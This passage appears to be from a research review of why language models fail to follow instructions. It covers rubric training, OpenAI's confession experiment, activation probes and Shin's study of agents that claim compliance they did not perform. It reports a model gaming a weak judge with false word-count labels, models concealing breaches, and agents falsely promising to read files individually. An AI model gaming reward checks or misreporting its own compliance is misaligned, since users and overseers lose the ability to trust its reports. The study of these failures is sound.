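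*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that models trained on medical and scientific rubrics learned to satisfy the training judge without writing answers that a stronger judge rated as better. It proposes ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model cannot keep optimizing for the same criteria. Ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. But if the judge always misses inferred claims, varying the criteria will not make it detect them.

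### Whether gains carry over to new constraints

A model might learn to follow instructions more carefully in general, or only to satisfy the kinds of constraint it was trained on. Goldstein and colleagues compared the two training sets on five benchmarks. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-7B's score, in percentage points, after 180 training steps.

| Benchmark | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
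|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set produced large gains only on the benchmarks that resembled it. Scores barely changed on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which use requirements written by people and resemble neither training set. The differences there are too small to show that LIFT-Train teaches a more general skill.

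Other studies found more transfer. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used programs to check constraints such as JSON format, and a learned scorer to judge others, such as writing in a particular author's style. They trained the scorer without human labels by assuming that an answer probably met a constraint if the prompt had included it, and probably did not otherwise.

The researchers then tested their models on constraints that were entirely different from those in training. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 55.2 to 60.7 on ComplexBench and from 25.2 to 27.0 on Collie, another benchmark of constrained writing. Transfer was less consistent for their strongest model, which improved on ComplexBench but fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on a general writing test.

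The programmatic checks helped even on these unfamiliar constraints. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the learned scorer alone, its Collie score fell to 20.1, below the untrained model's score.

Guo and colleagues also report gains on FollowBench, which they had not used for training. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 53.5% to 56.5%, although its score fell by 2.5 points on prompts with one constraint and rose by 12.3 on those with five. The training made prompts harder by adding constraints, so the model may have become better at handling several at once but less reliable on simple requests.

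### What the gains say about human raters

Programmatic rewards produced large gains without making the models any bigger, so inability cannot explain all of their earlier failures. The two remaining explanations are that RLHF may have rewarded apparent compliance until exact checks removed the incentive, or that the models may have had too little practice with these constraints.

The second explanation doesn't require raters to make mistakes, and it fits the choice of constraints better. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers already penalized visible format errors heavily, so a program should not help much by making those errors easier to find. It could still help by giving the model thousands of examples.

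Other constraints that a program can check, such as a banned letter, take people longer to check. If the original failures arose because people had difficulty checking compliance, training with automatic checks should produce larger gains on these constraints, provided that the models had similar practice with each type and room to improve. None of these studies makes that comparison.

The collapse in answer length supports a broader version of the hypothesis. Under IFTrain's reward, models neglected usefulness because the reward did not measure it, and RLHF could lead models to neglect unstated claims for the same reason. But the training experiments do not show that human raters failed to assess those claims.

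## What models say about their own compliance

A model that breaks a constraint may not detect the breach, or may detect it and not tell the user. These failures suggest different causes. For example, a model asked for five fields might return six without comment. If it can't tell five fields from six, rewarding honesty won't make it disclose the extra one. If it can, inability is a poor explanation for its silence, and the incentives in its training become a more likely one.

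### Rewarding a model for admitting a breach

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking learned to report on its own answers. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one in letter and spirit, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

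A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer. If the model broke an instruction and the judge missed it, the model keeps its reward for the answer and can earn more by admitting the breach.

One published example is a clear case of instruction hallucination. A user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and concluded, "We should approximate but may not be exact." It then wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. As printed, the first three sentences have 11, 19 and 20 words. In its confession, the model marked the word counts as failed and mentioned the labels.

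The model may have been unable to get the counts right, but that doesn't explain why it labeled them as correct. It had already expressed doubt in its reasoning before it wrote the letter.

The model learned to use the labels during training. OpenAI had deliberately used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. This judge was bad at counting, so the model could earn reward by labelling its sentences with the requested numbers. During training, the answers scored better with the weak judge but worse with a stronger evaluator. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

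This is close to the amplification that the RLHF hypothesis describes, because a model learned to appear to meet a constraint from a judge that checked it badly. The judge was a language model, so the experiment does not show that human raters have the same effect. But a rater who doesn't count the words could easily accept the same labels.

### When admitting a breach pays

False confessions could have fooled the weak judge too. OpenAI suggests that they did not, because a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge.

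Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose the judge accepts a false claim of compliance half of the time, but accepts an admission that quotes a 20-word sentence 90% of the time. Honesty then earns more, even though the judge is easy to fool. In general, admitting a breach pays if

$$P(\text{judge accepts a true admission}) > P(\text{judge accepts a false denial})$$

The judge is much more likely to accept an admission than a denial when a sentence has the wrong number of words, because it can count them once the confession points to the sentence. The gap could be much smaller when a summary of a forty-page inspection report includes an inferred reason. A judge that doesn't search the report might accept 95% of denials and 95% of admissions, which would leave the model with no incentive to admit anything. The training used no independent labels of whether each answer complied, so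 it depended on what the judge could verify. Confession training may therefore be weakest for the constraints that raters find hardest to check.

### How often the model kept quiet

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, instruction violations and hallucination, all unlike its training data. On average, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

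That percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it concealed about 9% of its failures, but if it misbehaved in a tenth, it concealed 44%. The average also combines very different tests, so it doesn't measure how often the model hides having broken an instruction in particular.

Almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. The model also sometimes confessed to breaches that had not occurred. Confessions still worked when it answered without writing out any reasoning, so it was not simply copying admissions from its earlier reasoning.

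These results suggest that GPT-5 Thinking can find many of its own breaches and will disclose them when it isn't penalized for doing so. They do not show that it had noticed the breaches while writing the answer. Counting the words in a finished sentence is much easier than planning a sentence of exactly 12 words, so the model may have checked only because the system message required it. In the chef's letter, the model's written reasoning shows that it had doubts before it answered. Without such evidence, a confession shows only that the model could have found the breach if it had checked.

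### Whether asking would be enough

It is unclear how much the confession training added. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and those reports showed no deliberate omissions. Training may have made the reports more thorough without making them more honest. OpenAI compared the model with a control trained without confessions, but that comparison cannot separate thoroughness from honesty if neither model deliberately omitted anything.

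A better test would use a model that denies its breaches when a user asks about them, and measure whether confession training stops the denials. It should also include an ordinary follow-up question, such as "Did you meet each requirement?", to check whether the special format matters.

This objection affects the method's value more than the question of cause. If a model reports its own breach as soon as someone asks, it was able to detect the breach, with or without special training.

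Smaller models, by contrast, often report compliance without checking. When small open models have to number every word before they report on their word counts, most of their false reports disappear. A false claim of compliance from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it was hiding anything, because it probably did not count the words.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used little computing power and data by the company's standards. OpenAI also points out that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. A user who receives six fields still has to request the report, read it and fix the answer.

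### Predicting compliance before the answer

Researchers can also look for signs of a coming failure inside the model. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If *h* is a list of these numbers, a typical probe estimates the chance of compliance as

$$P(\text{complies}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit examples in which they already know whether the model complied.

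In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) identified a direction in a model's representation of the input that predicts whether the response will comply. An account of the same work, *Do LLMs Internally “Know” When They Follow Instructions?*, reports that shifting the representation along this direction raised compliance more than random shifts did, without lowering response quality.

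"Know" may be too strong a word here. A signal present before the model writes its first word cannot be knowledge of a particular breach, because none has happened yet, but it could reflect how hard the prompt is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used similar probes to predict success on tasks in general and found that activations also carry information about how difficult people find a problem. A probe might therefore predict that a model will fail to write seven sentences with symmetrical word counts simply because few models can.

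If the direction only measured difficulty, shifting the representation along it should not make a model more likely to comply, but it did. The improvement suggests that the model had some unused ability to follow the instructions, which counts against inability as a full explanation. It does not show why the model left that ability unused, though habit or a reward that gave the constraint little weight could be responsible.

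Models are much worse at predicting their own compliance in words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rate, from 0 to 9, how confident they were that they would follow a prompt. The researchers tested each model on 600 prompts it had followed and 600 it had not. The ratings predicted compliance poorly, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the prompt's text is according to the model, did little better than guessing, so a model's familiarity with an instruction is apparently a poor guide to whether it will comply.

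Probes also have trouble with subtle errors, which matter most here. Heo et al. (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, found that existing uncertainty measures perform poorly when a model's error is subtle. Using internal states helped somewhat but was still inadequate in more complex cases. When an answer only appears to comply, its error is usually subtle, so a probe that catches obvious failures could miss it.

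Long reasoning also makes a model's success harder to predict from its activations. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that a linear probe scored 0.64 at predicting success from activations recorded before the answer, where guessing scores 0.5. A small neural network reading the same activations scored 0.76, so they contained some information that the linear probe could not use.

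### Which instructions the model still represents

A model might also break a constraint because it lost track of that constraint while writing. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to write a bulleted list of the instructions that a model represents as it generates a response. The interpreter reads activations from the last 128 tokens of the response and never receives the prompt.

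The training reward is mainly the share of true instructions on the list (*coverage*), minus 0.4 times the share of listed instructions that are unsupported. Suppose a model is answering the footbridge instruction, and the interpreter lists "use JSON", "give five fields" and "write for children". It has recovered two of the three constraints and invented one of its three bullets, so it scores

$$\frac{2}{3} - 0.4 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.53$$

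(There is also a penalty for lists that are much too long or too short, which does not apply here.) In the researchers' tests, the best competing method averaged about the same score, while PRISM averaged 0.754.

This kind of tool could help distinguish forgetting from the other explanations. If the interpreter recovered "stated claims only" from a model that was adding an inferred reason, the model had probably not forgotten the instruction. Recovering "use JSON" from a JSON answer would be weaker evidence, because the activations may only reflect the format of the text just written.

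Gressel and colleagues did not test whether models obeyed the instructions that PRISM recovered. They describe recovering the instructions a model represents as a first step towards finding the ones that steer its response. A model can represent a constraint and still not follow it if a habit, or a preference learned from raters, overrides it.

### Promises about hidden steps

Some instructions concern how a model should do a task, and the finished answer may not show whether the model followed them. Its reader is much like Lang and colleagues' raters, who see only part of an agent's work. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether AI agents follow such instructions by comparing their claims with logs of the tools they used. The gap is the share of sessions in which a model claims to follow the procedure, minus the share in which the log shows that it did.

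In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. They could open the files one at a time or use a tool that processed many at once. Shin used four versions of the prompt and ran each model ten times per version. The table shows the average percentage of files that the models read individually. The column headings are Shin's labels for the prompts.

| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
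|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

Shin emphasizes the 0% compliance rate in the default condition. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten default sessions and ignored it in all ten. But when the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually. The paper's own table contradicts its claim that all six models had a compliance rate of 0% across 1,380 sessions and all four kinds of prompt.

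The default result is also hard to interpret. The paper identifies the default prompt only as "check these files" and does not print any prompt in full, so it is unclear whether the default sessions included the procedure. If they did not, reading the files in a batch was sensible. However, Claude's agreement suggests that there was some procedure to agree to, and Shin elsewhere describes the task as "read each file individually".

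The table's other columns are also puzzling. Models read an average of 75% of files individually when the prompt mentioned a deadline, but only 66% when it banned batch reading, even though a deadline should, if anything, make a batch tool more attractive. The prompts may have differed in more than the quoted phrases. If so, the table cannot show which difference changed the models' behaviour.

Inability does not explain the default result well, since a single correction during the session led the models to comply in all 30 cases. Removing the batch tool raised individual reading from 0% to 75%, but this is weaker evidence about willingness because the models then had little choice.

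Compliance also varied between tasks. The average across the six models was 97% for recording a reason for each decision, 63% for reporting findings after each file, 20% for reading three sources individually before comparing them, and 4% for masking personal data before analysing it. The masking task offered no batch tool, so the temptation to use one cannot explain the low rate.

Shin attributes this pattern to RLHF rewarding detailed explanations but not steps that raters cannot see. Recorded reasons appear in the text, so this fits the prediction that models comply more where compliance is visible. But Shin did not measure how any reward model scored these behaviours. Shin inferred what training rewarded from what the models did, so the same results cannot also confirm the explanation.

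### What a text-only reward does to hidden behaviour

Shin also presents a theorem to show that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The user cares about the agent's behaviour *b*, but the reward *R(y)* depends only on the text *y*. If the same text can accompany different behaviour, then for a model that earns the highest possible reward, there is another that earns the same reward and serves the user better.

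This shows that the reward is indifferent to hidden behaviour, and does not show that it favours violations. Suppose two agents write identical reports, but one read the files individually and the other used the batch tool. Both get the same reward. In the formula for the exact RLHF optimum, a difference of zero gives

$$\exp\left(\frac{0}{\beta}\right) = 1$$

so training leaves the odds between the two behaviours where the SFT model had them. A careful SFT model would stay careful, and one that took shortcuts would continue to take them.

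The proof's stronger conclusion also relies on the claim that models prefer shortcuts because they take less work. This is a separate claim about training that does not follow from the theorem's listed assumptions. It may still be true, for example if training limits the number of steps or long sessions produce worse reports.

The proof also has a technical problem. It defines behaviour as a function of the text and the environment, so a model in a given environment cannot act differently while writing the same text. A later step assumes that it can. Treating the tool calls as a separate choice would fix this, but the result would still be indifference.

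The gap between promised and actual compliance could grow even if violations do not increase. Suppose an SFT model promises to follow a procedure in 50% of sessions and follows it in 40%. If raters like such promises, RLHF might raise the promise rate to 90% without changing the behaviour, and the gap would rise from 10 points to 50. RLHF could plausibly teach apparent compliance in this way. It would require only that raters reward the promise and cannot see whether the model keeps it.

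### What readers can detect from text

Another of Shin's theorems says that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. It divides behaviour *B* into a part that the text *Y* predicts and a remainder:

$$D = B - \mathbb{E}[B \mid Y]$$

The theorem is that no function of the text carries information about *D*. It relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result that analysing a message cannot add information.

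For a yes-or-no question such as "Did the agent follow the procedure?", the theorem's key assumption, that the remainder is statistically independent of the text, contains most of its conclusion. Let *p* be the chance of compliance given a particular text. The remainder is 1 − *p* if the agent complied and −*p* if it did not. Those values change with *p*, so among texts that leave compliance uncertain, the remainder can be independent of the text only if *p* is the same for all of them. The theorem therefore assumes that these texts give no information about whether the agent complied.

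Real reports can contain clues about how the agent handled the files. Shin planted errors in the files, for instance, so a report that describes an error in the thirty-seventh file is some evidence that the agent processed that file. Experiments would be needed to determine whether such clues distinguish individual reading from batch reading.

Shin acknowledges that the theorem does not apply when the text shows whether the model met a constraint. This is the case for most of the constraints researchers have used to study instruction hallucination, including all three in the footbridge instruction if the reader has the source.

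Shin gave non-expert volunteers the text from 29 items and asked them to distinguish genuine, partial and false compliance. One rater had information about the tools, so the main analysis uses the other nine. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.130. The majority did not correctly identify any of the 15 compliant items.

Shin says that the theorem predicts this result, but guessing evenly among three categories would identify about five of the 15. The raters identified none, which suggests that they were reluctant to call anything compliant. This fits poorly with the idea that people readily accept an agent's promises, though volunteers who know they are looking for false compliance may be unusually suspicious.

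Six language models did better on the same items, averaging between 40% and 53%, with a best score of 60%. A judge that called every item compliant would have scored 52%, since 15 of the 29 items were compliant, so the text may have been almost no help to the models. Shin instead compares their scores with the 33% expected from guessing among three categories. Programs that read the tool logs were at least 95% accurate at deciding whether an agent had complied.

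### No comparison before and after RLHF

Shin tested finished models, so the experiments cannot show whether RLHF created, widened or reduced the gap. A small pilot applied extra SFT to two open models, using sessions in which agents had followed the procedure. The models then chose the right tool 67% of the time but never completed the whole procedure. Shin suggests that earlier RLHF kept them from doing so. But the pilot used only 24 sessions and did not test versions of the models from before RLHF, so limited ability or too few examples could also explain the result.

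A direct test would put the full procedure in every prompt, then compare the same model's promises and tool logs before and after RLHF. If promises rose while compliance did not, raters would be a likely cause. Much of the method already exists. Shin says that none of about 75 earlier benchmarks measured whether agents followed a user's procedure, but *OctoBench* (2026) records everything a coding agent does and checks it against a list of yes-or-no requirements, so it can detect a rule broken along the way even when the final result looks correct.
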